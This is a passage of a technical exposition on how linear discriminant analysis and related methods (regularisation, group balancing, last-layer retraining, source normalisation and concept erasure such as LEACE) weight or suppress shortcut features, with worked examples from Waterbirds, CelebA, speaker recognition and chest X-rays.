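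Something similar may explain the result on MultiNLI, where whitening moved the BERT probe towards lower-variance directions but left worst-group accuracy about the same. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature in BERT's representation, and that a classifier may need them to recognise some relations between sentences. If it does need them, negation would be partly a core feature, and a probe that ignored it would lose accuracy. DeBERTa, another language model, had much higher worst-group accuracy than BERT, but whitening again made little difference.

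These tests on language models cover only one dataset and one shortcut. They compare versions of logistic regression and do not include a difference-in-means probe, which would be the most sensitive to the scale of the shortcut. Whether that probe would do worse than a logistic probe on a given representation depends on the same comparison of within-class variances. For the faint shortcut above, the difference-in-means direction has r = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, the lowest of the three.

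## What small samples and regularisation do to shortcut weights

LDA suppresses a shortcut because minority examples make the shortcut feature vary within classes. The formula for r treats this variance as known, but in practice LDA estimates it from the training sample, and a small sample may contain few or no minority examples.

### Samples without minority examples

If a shortcut feature agrees with the label in each example independently with probability p, the probability that a sample of n examples contains no minority examples, where the two disagree, is pⁿ. At 99% agreement, this probability is about 37% for 100 examples and falls below 5% at about 300.

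In a sample without minority examples, a noiseless background is constant within each class. Its estimated within-class variance is zero, so Fisher's criterion is infinite for the background alone, as it would be for a perfect core feature. The table shows how r depends on the number of minority examples among 50 waterbirds and 50 landbirds, for a body score with σ_c² = 0.25 and a noiseless background with 99% agreement. With unlimited data, r would be 6.2.

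| Minority examples in the sample | Probability | r for LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | no finite value |
| 1 | 37% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 18% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 6% | 2.0 |

Missing minority examples matter less if the shortcut is noisy. With σ_s² = 0.25, r is 1 in a sample with no minority examples, compared with 0.85 for unlimited data.

A dataset can also be small relative to its number of features. Deep feature reweighting, for example, fits a probe to equal numbers of examples from each group. Holstege and colleagues drew these groups from the Waterbirds validation set, where only 13 of the 1,199 photographs show waterbirds on land. A balanced sample of the four groups can therefore contain at most 52 photographs without repeats, while ResNet-50's final representation has 2,048 features.

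### Remedies for a singular covariance matrix

*A Harmonic Mean Linear Discriminant Analysis for Robust Image Classification* (2016) notes that the within-class scatter matrix S_W has rank at most n − K, where n is the number of samples and K the number of classes. With 52 photographs in two classes, the data can vary within classes along at most 50 independent directions. Any remaining directions form the null space of S_W, and their presence means the matrix has no inverse. The usual remedies for this differ greatly in how they treat a shortcut that lies in the null space.

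*The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (Krijthe and Loog, 2016) describes using the *pseudoinverse* as removing the directions with zero estimated variance and training the classifier in the remaining space. In the example above, the background therefore gets no weight if the sample has no minority examples, but r = 6.3 if the sample has one. The background must also be exactly constant to get no weight. Measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would raise r from zero to 250,000.

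The result also depends on which scatter matrix the software uses. The within-class and total scatter normally give the same LDA direction, but Krijthe and Loog point out that the directions can differ when features outnumber examples. They also differ when a shortcut always agrees with the class label. The background varies between classes, so the total covariance matrix, which has 1.25 and 1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, is invertible. Multiplying its inverse by the difference in means gives all the weight to the background, whereas using the pseudoinverse of the within-class scatter gives the background none. *Revisiting Classical Multiclass Linear Discriminant Analysis with a Novel Prototype-based Interpretable Solution* (2022) warns more generally that using this pseudoinverse may change the objective that LDA maximises.

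Qu and Pei (2026), in *Structure and Regularization of Fused Objectives in Kernel Discriminant Analysis*, found a more extreme problem in kernel LDA, which works with similarities between pairs of examples instead of the features. When the similarity matrix has the highest possible rank, their pseudoinverse version cancels the between-class term exactly, so rounding errors determine the directions the software returns. Changing the features by about one part in a trillion affected the results.

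Null-space LDA keeps the directions that the pseudoinverse discards. *A theoretical contribution to the fast implementation of null linear discriminant analysis* (2014) explains that the method first finds the null space of S_W and then maximises the between-class scatter within it. All training examples of a class therefore project to the same point. If the null space contains only a constant background, the background gets all the weight.

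With many noise features, null-space LDA can instead map each class to one point by fitting every example's noise. For two classes, it then finds the shortest w that gives every training example the same margin. The margin formula in the previous section therefore gives the relative shortcut weight r, where t is the squared length of a noise vector divided by the number of examples. With σ_c² = 0.0225, a noiseless shortcut at ±1, 90% agreement and t = 1, r is 0.60, compared with 0.05 for LDA with unlimited data. *A Convex formulation for linear discriminant analysis* notes that null-space LDA tends to overfit.

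Another remedy is to reduce the data with PCA before applying LDA, as in Fisherfaces. This can remove the direction LDA uses to distinguish the shortcut from the core feature. In the same example, the body score and background vary together so closely that the first principal component gives them nearly equal weight. The second component is roughly the difference between them and has about a tenth of the variance. If PCA discards the second component, LDA can no longer change the relative weights of the two features, and r stays at 0.99.

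PCA works better as a way to estimate the covariance. Chen and Tang (2021), in *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure*, assume that a few directions have large variances and the rest share one small variance. They estimate the large variances separately and replace the small ones with their average, then keep only the whitened features that best separate the classes. They prove that the error rate approaches the best possible rate if few whitened features differ between the classes and the sample is large enough. This guarantee applies to data from the training distribution, where using a shortcut can be optimal.

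### Adding λ to every variance

The most common remedy is to add a positive number λ to every diagonal entry of the within-class covariance matrix. On the standard scale, this turns the formula for r into

r(λ) = ρ(σ_c² + λ) / (σ_s² + 1 − ρ² + λ).

Subtracting ρ gives

r(λ) − ρ = ρ(σ_c² − σ_s² − 1 + ρ²) / (σ_s² + 1 − ρ² + λ).

The numerator doesn't depend on λ, and the denominator grows with it. Regularisation therefore moves r towards ρ without crossing it. It raises the weight of a shortcut that LDA suppresses and lowers the weight of one that LDA amplifies. As λ grows, the projection approaches the difference-in-means direction.

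The table shows both cases. The clear body score has σ_c² = 0.0225, with a noiseless background and ρ = 0.8. The noisy body score has σ_c² = 1, with σ_s² = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9.

| λ | r, clear body score | Minority error | r, noisy body score | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | almost 0% | 4.5 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | almost 0% | 3.3 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 7% | 0.97 | 49% |
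| no limit | 0.80 | 9% | 0.90 | 46% |

With the noisy body score, λ = 1 also lowers the overall error on the training distribution, from 5.0% to 4.1%. LDA gives a two-valued background too much weight even for that distribution, and regularisation partly corrects this.

A positive λ also makes r finite when the sample has no minority examples. In the 100-photograph example, λ = 0.1 gives r = 3.5 with no minority examples and 2.5 with one. The weight no longer jumps, but the background still has far more influence than the body score. Regularisation limits the weight of any feature with a small estimated variance, whether or not it is a shortcut.

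These figures assume that both features are on the standard scale. If the background is recorded as ±10, the denominator contains λ/100 instead of λ. With the clear body score, λ = 1 then raises r from 0.05 to 2.2, and LDA misclassifies the average minority example. Features therefore need comparable units before anyone adds the same λ to all their variances, although ordinary LDA doesn't depend on units.

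The formula for r(λ) has the same form as the margin formula because noise features act as regularisation. If the background is at ±1 and noise features far outnumber the examples, the effective value of λ is λ + t. This agrees with Qu and Pei's theorem that regularised LDA approaches null-space LDA as the added variance approaches zero, and that only the between-class scatter matters as the added variance grows without limit.

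Regularisation also improved accuracy in their experiments. They compared seven combinations of total, between-class and within-class scatter with four regularised versions on six tasks, including one with only 15 patients and 300 selected genes. They used validation data to choose the best version from each group, and the regularised one was more accurate on every task, by 0.8 to 5.7 points. They did not test what happens when a shortcut stops agreeing with the label.

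Choosing λ by ordinary validation accuracy can increase reliance on a shortcut. If neither feature has any noise, r(λ) = ρλ/(1 − ρ² + λ), which is zero at λ = 0 and rises with λ. Bombari and Mondelli proved a related result for penalised regression, using a covariance to measure reliance on the shortcut. When the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance and there are enough examples, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where this covariance still rises with the penalty. Increasing the penalty initially reduces the noise in the estimated weights, which lowers the test loss even as reliance on the shortcut grows.

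Their measure eventually falls back to zero because a very large penalty shrinks all predictions towards zero. In the two-feature version with ρ = 0.8, the measure peaks at λ = 0.6. The relative weight r keeps rising beyond that point. The classifier's dependence on the shortcut rises with it, because changing the length of w does not change the decisions of a classifier with its threshold at zero.

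### Noise when features and examples are nearly equal in number

Even an invertible covariance matrix can be a poor estimate. *Regularized Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2021) notes that the estimated scatter overstates large variances and understates small ones, and traces the practice of adding λ back to Friedman's 1989 work. Suppose 900 uncorrelated normal features all have a variance of 1 and the sample has 1,000 examples. The estimated variance then ranges from about 0.003 to 3.8 across directions. LDA divides by these estimates, so it multiplies chance differences between the class means by nearly 400 in the directions where the sample happens to vary least.

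*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives an exact formula for least-squares regression on independent normal features. With d features and n examples, the squared prediction error contains the noise variance multiplied by 1 + d/(n − d − 1) when d is at most n − 2, and by 1 + n/(d − n − 1) when d is at least n + 2. With 100 examples, the multiplier is:

| Features | Noise multiplier |
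|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 11 |
| 98 | 99 |
| 102 | 101 |
| 110 | 12 |
| 200 | 2.0 |

The multiplier falls again beyond 102 features because the regression can spread the fit over more directions, each with a smaller weight. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) reports that researchers first observed this peak in 1989, for LDA with a pseudoinverse. The same behaviour in neural networks is now called double descent.

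Adding examples can make the classifier worse. To find out why, Krijthe and Loog added two labelled examples to a training set with fewer examples than features. This usually raised the error. When they kept the number of directions used in the inverse fixed, the same two examples tended to lower the error. The harm came from the new directions, whose variances the sample could barely estimate.

When there are more examples than features, an approximate formula for the classification error separates errors in the means from errors in the covariance. For two normal classes in 50 dimensions, with means 4 standard deviations apart, it gives an error of 36% with 52 examples, 9% with 100 and 3% with 500. The best possible error is 2.3%.

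A small λ can remove most of this noise. In the example with 900 features, λ = 0.1 raises the smallest variance from 0.003 to 0.103, so the largest multiplier falls from nearly 400 to about 10. For the clear body score above, the same λ raises r from 0.05 to 0.21, which hardly affects the minority error.

*Shrinkage* estimates from the data how much to correct the variances. Holstege and colleagues used a nonlinear method by Ledoit and Wolf that leaves the principal directions unchanged but adjusts the variance along each separately. In the 900-feature example, an ideal adjustment would move every estimate back towards 1. If the number of features is fixed, the adjustments disappear as the sample grows, so r returns to its LDA value, which does not happen with a fixed λ. But shrinkage uses the same sample covariance, so it cannot supply disagreements that are missing from the sample.

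In an appendix, Holstege and colleagues compared the shrinkage estimate with the ordinary sample covariance. In their simulation with 1,000 training examples, whitening with the sample covariance performed poorly when there were also 1,000 noise features. The classifier could then use inflated noise directions to fit the training examples. With fewer noise features, the classifier was very unlikely to be able to fit the labels using noise.

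The choice of covariance estimate mattered much less on real benchmarks. Shrinkage gave higher average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the two estimates performed almost equally on MultiNLI. MultiNLI has 206,175 training examples, far more than the number of features, so the sample covariance is already accurate. Waterbirds has more than twice as many training examples as features, which also puts it well away from the peak. The benefit of whitening on the two image benchmarks therefore did not depend much on shrinkage, but these tests provide little evidence about probes fitted to a few hundred examples.

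### Methods that rely on class means

When features far outnumber examples, some methods estimate only part of the covariance. *Geometric Dimensionality Reduction for Subsequent Classification* (Vogelstein, Bridgeford and colleagues, 2017) proposed linear optimal low-rank projection (LOL) for data such as brain scans with more than 500 million features. For two classes, LOL computes the difference between the class means, subtracts each class mean from its examples, and finds the few directions in which the remaining variation is greatest. It then projects the data onto these directions and the difference in means, and applies LDA to the result.

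The simulations used 100 examples with 1,000 features, reduced to three dimensions. When the classes differed mainly in low-variance directions, a version of LDA that kept only the highest-variance within-class directions did no better than guessing. LOL came close to the best possible classifier because it always includes the difference between the class means. For normally distributed classes, LOL is also provably at least as good as this reduced version of LDA when there are at least as many features as examples and the sample is large enough.

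LOL's effect on a shortcut depends on which directions it keeps. The difference in means contains the background at r = ρ, and the final LDA step can change r only if another kept direction separates the background from the body score. If brightness and other nuisances vary more than both the background and the body score, they fill all the remaining directions, and r stays at ρ. For the clear body score in the λ table, r is then 0.8 instead of 0.05, because LOL leaves out the full covariance correction that reduces the shortcut's weight in LDA. For the noisy body score, where the same correction amplifies the shortcut, r is 0.9 instead of 4.5.

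A less drastic simplification is to estimate each feature's variance but ignore all correlations. Chen and Tang cite a proof by Bickel and Levina (2004) that LDA with a pseudoinverse can do as badly as guessing in high dimensions, and that this simpler rule typically does better. With one core feature and one shortcut feature whose noises are independent, the simpler rule gives the same r as LDA.

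The two methods differ greatly when many features respond to the background. In the earlier example with 95% agreement, a core clarity of 4 and a shortcut clarity of 100, r was 1.13 for LDA and 22.5 with the shortcut's coefficient left at ρ. Suppose the shortcut's clarity comes from 100 features with a clarity of 1 each, and all noises are independent. These features shift together when a background disagrees with its label, but the simpler rule leaves out this shared shift and includes only the small extra variance in each feature. It therefore divides the coefficient by 1.19 instead of 20, and r is 18.9.

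## Changing the data or the scatter matrices so that a shortcut is suppressed

LDA gives weight to a shortcut because the shortcut's average differs between the classes. If waterbirds and landbirds had water behind them equally often, ρ and r would both be zero. The background would then be a nuisance feature, and LDA would suppress it as it suppresses brightness. Developers can create this balance by changing the training data. They can also correct the scatter matrices, or remove the background from the features before fitting LDA.

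### Balancing the groups

In the ten photographs from the first section, each class has four birds on the usual background and one on the other. Suppose the odd one counts four times. The average body score of the waterbirds is still 1, but their average background is now (4 − 4)/8 = 0. The same holds for the landbirds with the signs reversed, so δ = (2, 0). The within-class scatter is 2 for the body score and 16 for the background, the cross-products still cancel, and

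w = (2/2, 0/16) = (1, 0).

Before the reweighting, r was 0.19 and LDA misclassified a waterbird on land with a body score of 0.1, which it now classifies correctly.

Suppressing the shortcut lowers accuracy on data like the training set, because LDA now has the error rates given earlier for the body score alone. With 95% agreement and the noisy body score (σ_c² = 1, σ_s² = 0.01), the minority error falls from 99.9% to 15.9%, but the overall error rises from 5.0% to 15.9%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the correlation is to break.

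To compute the weights, someone has to record the background of every training photograph as well as the species. Species labels alone are not enough, because giving a whole class more weight doesn't change its mean, so δ stays the same. The classes in the ten photographs were also already balanced.

For LDA, the four groups can differ in size as long as both classes have the same share of water backgrounds. On Waterbirds, cutting every group down to the size of the smallest leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 photographs. Keeping all the waterbirds, and discarding landbirds on land until 95% of the remaining landbirds are on water, leaves about 1,300. However, the background then has a within-class variance of only 0.19, instead of 1 with equal groups, so LDA gives more weight to any remaining difference in means.

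Balancing doesn't remove a weight that comes from shared noise. If the noise in the two features has covariance q, setting ρ to zero in the earlier formula gives r = −q/(σ_s² + 1). With noise variances of 0.25 and a noise correlation of 0.5, r is −0.1. The error is then 3.0% when the background agrees with the label and 1.1% when it doesn't.

### Retraining the last layer of a network

For neural networks, the least computationally demanding way to use balanced data is to train the network as usual, then refit only its last layer on held-out examples. Deep feature reweighting does this with groups of equal size, and it worked better on Waterbirds with whitening, as the section on maximum-margin classifiers described. Earlier studies had found that retraining helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, so the improvement seemed to require no balanced data.

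Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for the reason. Their first guess involved how features cluster around their class means during training, but their measurements didn't support it. They then tested group balance directly by varying the group ratio, which is the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples, from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set. They removed examples to set the ratio, while keeping the classes balanced and the total amount of data at each stage constant.

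The formula for r suggests what to expect from these ratios. The table uses LDA with both noise variances at 0.25.

| Group ratio | Agreement rate | r for LDA | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.52 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.35 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 0.21 | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.07 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 2.3% |

Most of the improvement comes well before the groups are equal, so even an imperfectly balanced held-out set should help.

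Hill and colleagues compared retraining with ordinary training on all the data, including the held-out examples. Retraining significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. Accuracy after retraining at a given ratio was close to that of a network trained from the start at the same ratio, most clearly on CivilComments.

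They also correlated the worst-group accuracies of the two procedures. The average coefficient was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but only about 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. One CelebA coefficient was 0.35. The direct comparison of accuracies is better evidence, because these correlations use just five group ratios and would be high even if one procedure were always ten points worse than the other.

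On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing earlier work in which the best balance for MultiNLI kept the majority groups larger. The drop also fits the earlier suggestion that negation is partly a core feature in this dataset, since balancing removes whatever real information negation carries.

Retraining never clearly beat ordinary training when the groups kept their usual benchmark sizes and no balancing was used. The gains reported in earlier studies therefore had other explanations. On Waterbirds, those studies had retrained on half of the standard validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had started from networks weakened by a poor method of class balancing, which left retraining more room to improve.

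Automatic feature reweighting balances the groups indirectly, without group labels. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp̂), where p̂ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.2 counts about 20 times as much as one with p̂ = 0.95. If minority examples have p̂ = 0.2 and majority examples have p̂ = 0.95, the weights roughly cancel a 19-to-1 imbalance between the groups.

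The balancing method also matters. When Hill and colleagues trained a whole network and balanced the groups by sampling minority examples more often or weighting them more heavily, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed as training went on. Discarding majority examples avoided the collapse, and on CelebA it was also the best method for retraining the last layer.

In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang try another way to do without group labels. They collect held-out examples from different classes that the network assigns to the same class, and search for a small set of directions that leads the network to that prediction for all of them. They then refit the last layer so that it classifies the examples correctly but does badly when given only those directions. The method assumes that whatever misled the network is a shortcut. This is true if the network mistakes a waterbird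 for a landbird because of the land background, but if the mistake comes from the waterbird's unusually short bill, the search could pick out bill length, which is a core feature.

### Correcting the scatter matrices

In speaker recognition, each class is a person, so balancing the data would require recordings of every person through every kind of channel, which developers seldom have. If some speakers use only telephones and others only microphones, the channel's effects become part of the speakers' means, and LDA treats them as part of the speakers' identities.

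Source-normalised LDA corrects the between-speaker scatter for this. It compares each speaker's mean with the mean of all recordings from the same source, instead of the mean of the whole dataset:

S_B = Σ_j Σ_k n_jk (μ_jk − μ_j)(μ_jk − μ_j)ᵀ,

where μ_jk is the mean of the n_jk recordings of speaker k from source j, and μ_j is the mean of all recordings from source j. The within-speaker scatter is what remains of the total, S_W = S_T − S_B. Differences between sources therefore move from the between-speaker scatter to the within-speaker scatter, where LDA suppresses them.

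One example has four equally common speakers and two features, a voice score and a channel value. Two speakers use only telephones, with an average channel value of +1, and two use only microphones, with an average of −1. In each pair, one speaker has an average voice score of +1 and the other −1. Within speakers, the voice score has a variance of 0.25 and the channel value a variance of 0.01. In ordinary LDA, the ratio of between-speaker to within-speaker variance is 1/0.25 = 4 for the voice and 1/0.01 = 100 for the channel, so the first direction is the channel. After source normalisation, the ratio is still 4 for the voice but 0/1.01 = 0 for the channel.

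McLaren and van Leeuwen (2012), in *Source-Normalized LDA for robust Speaker Recognition using i-vectors from multiple sources*, tested the method on the 2008 and 2010 NIST evaluations. Compared with ordinary LDA, it achieved relative reductions of up to 38% in the equal error rate and up to 44% in the minimum detection cost, which weights the two kinds of error by how much they matter. The largest reductions came when the training and test channels differed or suitable training data were scarce. The method also improved results on telephone speech alone. A variant in McLaren and van Leeuwen (2011), *To weight or not to weight*, gives the sources different weights when averaging their covariance matrices. McLaren, Mandasari and van Leeuwen (2012), in *Source normalization for language-independent speaker recognition using i-vectors*, built the same correction into within-class covariance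 normalisation, the whitening step of LDA.

The correction assumes that the sources contain similar speakers. Suppose the telephone speakers have average voice scores of 2 and 0, and the microphone speakers 0 and −2. The method treats the whole difference between the source means as a channel effect, although that difference accounts for half of the separation between voices. Its first direction is the voice score minus 0.99 times the channel value. The telephone speaker at 2 and the microphone speaker at 0 then have average projected values of 1.01 and 0.99, so the projection barely separates two people whose voices are four standard deviations apart.

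### Centring and whitening within each source

A simpler correction is to subtract each source's mean from its examples before fitting any classifier. This works when each source shifts all its examples by the same vector and all sources have the same mix of classes. It fails when the mix differs between sources, as it does with a shortcut.

The earlier model of a photograph, x = y·u_c + a·u_s + noise, shows why. With equally common classes, the average of the label y among photographs with background a is ρa, so their mean is a(u_s + ρu_c). Subtracting it leaves

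(y − ρa)u_c + noise.

The background vector u_s is gone, but so is part of the core signal. The average distance from the threshold along u_c shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ in the majority groups and grows to 1 + ρ in the minority groups. In the ten photographs, ρ is 0.6, so a waterbird on water with a body score of 0.5 moves to −0.1. Four of the ten photographs are now on the wrong side of the threshold, although the body score alone classified all ten correctly.

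*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing an attribute from a representation, gives this operation a different justification. It proves that if the attribute is known for every example, including new ones, the smallest change that makes the features uncorrelated with the attribute is to subtract what a regression on it predicts. For a two-valued attribute, this amounts to centring the features within each group and adding back the overall mean. This change is the smallest one to the features, but it is not the least harmful one for the classifier.

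Centring can make the attribute easier to detect within a class. After centring, waterbirds on water average 1 − ρ along the core direction and waterbirds on land average 1 + ρ, so the body score differs by background. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect on chest X-rays in which chest tubes often accompany a collapsed lung. Subtracting the overall effect of the tube made a small neural network better at identifying which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube than it had been on the original features.

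Estimating the shift within classes fixes this. Waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land differ on average by 2u_s, which has no core component, so subtracting a·u_s removes only the background. The estimate requires species labels, and the subtraction requires knowing the background of each new photograph.

Whitening within each source goes further than centring and gives all sources the same covariance as well as the same mean. This helps when one microphone stretches all its measurements, which centring can't correct. But a source's covariance also depends on the distance between its classes. Suppose half of the birds from one camera are waterbirds, but only 5% of those from another. With a noise variance of 0.25, the body score has a variance of 1.25 at the first camera and 0.44 at the second. Dividing by the standard deviations puts the two species 1.8 units apart at the first camera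 and 3.0 at the second, although the birds are the same. Whitening also needs enough examples from each source to estimate a covariance matrix, whereas centring needs only enough to estimate a mean.

### Deleting the direction of an attribute

Several methods use attribute labels only to find a direction, then delete that direction from every example, so they don't need to know the attribute of new examples. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) compares the main ones.

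Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the component of every example along the classifier's weights, and repeats both steps until a new classifier cannot predict the attribute. Mean projection needs only one step, which removes the component of every example along the line joining the attribute's two group means. The means then coincide, so no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess.

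LEACE also makes the means coincide, but with the smallest average squared change to the features. It whitens the data, removes the direction between the attribute's group means, and reverses the whitening. If d is the difference between those means, Σ the total covariance and μ the overall mean, an example x becomes

x − d · dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

Σ⁻¹d is the LDA direction when the attribute is the label, so LEACE in effect uses LDA to estimate each photograph's background and then subtracts the corresponding shift.

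The difficulty is again that the shift contains core signal, because d = 2(u_s + ρu_c). Let w be the weights of any linear classifier fitted after the deletion, expressed in the original features. Since it can't respond to d, wᵀu_s + ρwᵀu_c = 0, or

wᵀu_s = −ρ wᵀu_c.

The relative shortcut weight is therefore −ρ, so the classifier uses the background in reverse instead of ignoring it. It gives a waterbird on water a lower waterbird score than one on land. The errors below are for 95% agreement and a noise variance of 0.25 for each of the two features.

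| Classifier | r | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA on the original features | 0.51 | 0.4% | 19% |
| Any linear classifier after LEACE or mean projection | −0.9 | 44% | 0.2% |
| LDA on balanced groups | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

INLP does even worse here. An LDA classifier for the background gives the body score about half the weight of the background score, so deleting the classifier's direction leaves the body score minus 0.51 times the background score. The two group means differ along this combination, so it still predicts the background. INLP therefore deletes it too, leaving no features.

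Adding features can reduce the noise but can't change the ratio of −ρ. He and colleagues prove more generally that if the label and the attribute are correlated and the attribute's group means are equal, no linear score can both separate the classes and have the same average for both attribute values within each class.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tried to limit the damage with SPLICE, which deletes the same direction but leaves the covariance between the features and the label unchanged. They also prove that all methods that delete the same direction give the same predictions if someone refits an unpenalised linear classifier afterwards, so SPLICE can't avoid the ratio of −ρ either.

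SPLICE can help when the classifier penalizes large weights, because LEACE may leave the useful directions so small that using them requires large weights. To test this, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters removed gender from a language model's representation of short biographies and predicted whether the subject was a professor. They varied the correlation between gender and profession in the training set and removed the correlation from the test set. When the training correlation was high, SPLICE had better average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and mean projection.

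SPLICE can preserve more useful information than LEACE when the classifier is not refitted. In the language model Llama 3 8B, removing gender stereotypes with LEACE also weakened the effect of real gender information, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". Before removal, one unit of that information multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. The factor fell to 7.7 after LEACE and to 13.4 after SPLICE.

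### Deleting the within-class direction instead

He and colleagues changed which direction to delete. Their method, task-conditional LEACE, removes the covariance between the features and the attribute within each class. In the bird model this covariance lies along u_s alone, so removing it leaves the core signal intact and any later linear classifier has r = 0. Fitting LEACE to group-balanced data would have the same effect, since d is then 2u_s. Both approaches need the label and the attribute for the training examples, but not for new ones.

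They tested the method on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, which 1,423 of the images showed. A collapsed lung was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The difference, 0.77, serves as ρ. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random image with a collapsed lung scores higher than a random one without. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

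| Comparison | Original features | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung with tube against neither, linear probe | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Collapsed lung without tube against neither, linear probe | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| All images, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

On the original features, the linear probe found collapsed lungs more easily when there was a tube. After LEACE, it found them much less easily when there was a tube, a reversal that a weight of −ρ predicts. Task-conditional LEACE avoided the reversal and three quarters of the overall loss in performance. The neural network lost little with either method, so a non-linear classifier could still use much of the deleted information.

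The third row matters most to a doctor who wants to detect untreated patients. Both images in each of its pairs lack a tube, so the shortcut can't help directly, and neither method improved on the original features. Only about 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so one of the within-class directions is hard to estimate with 768 features. He and colleagues also designed the method to protect privacy, and they tested it on images with the same correlation as the training set. The results therefore show how much removal reduces performance while the correlation holds, but not how much it helps when the correlation breaks.

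The loss in performance was smaller on CelebA, in tests of 85 pairs of facial attributes with four image networks. LEACE's main loss came from pairs of images with different attribute values. It averaged only 0.011 to 0.014 in AUROC because most attribute pairs were weakly correlated, but it was 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly correlated third. A formula based on the factors 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ explained at least 92% of the variation between attribute pairs, using only measurements made before the deletion. Task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in the most correlated third. But over all 85 pairs, its advantage wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it did slightly worse than LEACE when correlations were weak.

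### When removing a shortcut lowers accuracy

Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even when it leaves the core features unchanged. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves this for noiseless linear regression with fewer examples than features. The label is y = θᵀz and the shortcut is s = βᵀz, where z holds the core features, so the shortcut adds no information. The regression returns the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly.

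In their simplest example, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, the shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example has z = (1, 0), y = 2 and s = 1. Without the shortcut, the regression learns the weights (2, 0) for z₁ and z₂, because the training example gives no information about z₂. With the shortcut, the minimum-norm solution gives a weight of 1 to z₁ and 1 to s. Since s contains αz₂, this is equivalent to weights of (2, α) on z₁ and z₂. The true weight of z₂ is 2, so keeping the shortcut helps if α is between 0 and 4 and hurts if α is negative or above 4.

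For the general condition, let Π project onto the directions that occur in the training examples, and let M = (I − Π)Σ(I − Π) be the covariance of the test data in the remaining directions. The regression gives the shortcut the weight

v = βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ).

Removing the shortcut raises the error exactly when the shortcut relates to the label in the same way in the unseen directions as in the seen ones (v has the same sign as βᵀMθ) and its weight is not too large (|v| < 2|βᵀMθ| / βᵀMβ).

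This condition depends on the core features of the test data, so balancing the groups doesn't determine whether removing the shortcut will help. Balancing also doesn't guarantee that the shortcut's weight is zero here. Suppose the training set has one example from each of the four groups, and their core-feature vectors are perpendicular, with a squared length of 1 when the shortcut agrees with the label and 4 when it disagrees. The shortcut is uncorrelated with the label, yet its weight is 1.5/3.5 = 0.43, because examples with shorter vectors need larger weights to fit, and the shortcut helps fit them. LDA on balanced groups avoids this only if there are enough examples to estimate the covariance.

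Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another that is correlated with it. Khani and Liang trained small networks to predict whether a celebrity in CelebA was wearing lipstick, with earrings as a shortcut. When they stopped giving the networks hair colour as an additional input, accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

They then removed the earrings input as well, although earrings were still visible in the pictures. The networks had 1,000 labelled examples, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

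| Group | Share of data | With earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, while accuracy on the worst group rose by 26. The drop in the paper's title therefore applies to data like the training set, and someone who expects the correlation to stop holding would still remove the input. In a similar experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew and left fewer directions unseen, as the theory predicts.

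Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy with unlabelled pictures. The network with the earrings input labelled 50,000 of them, and then a network without that input learned from both these labels and the original ones. The second network averaged 83.2% accuracy and kept an accuracy of 58.7% in the worst group.

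## What neural networks do when they learn the projection themselves

The methods in the previous sections chose weights for fixed features. A neural network trained end to end also changes the features. As it learns finer details of bills and feet, its internal body score becomes less noisy, so the variance σ_c² in the formula for r depends on training, as does σ_s², the noise in its background feature.

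A network may learn to recognise water long before it learns to recognise a bill. The table shows such a network at successive stages, with 95% agreement. Its background feature already has a noise variance of only 0.01, while its body score gets steadily clearer. LDA refits the last layer at each stage.

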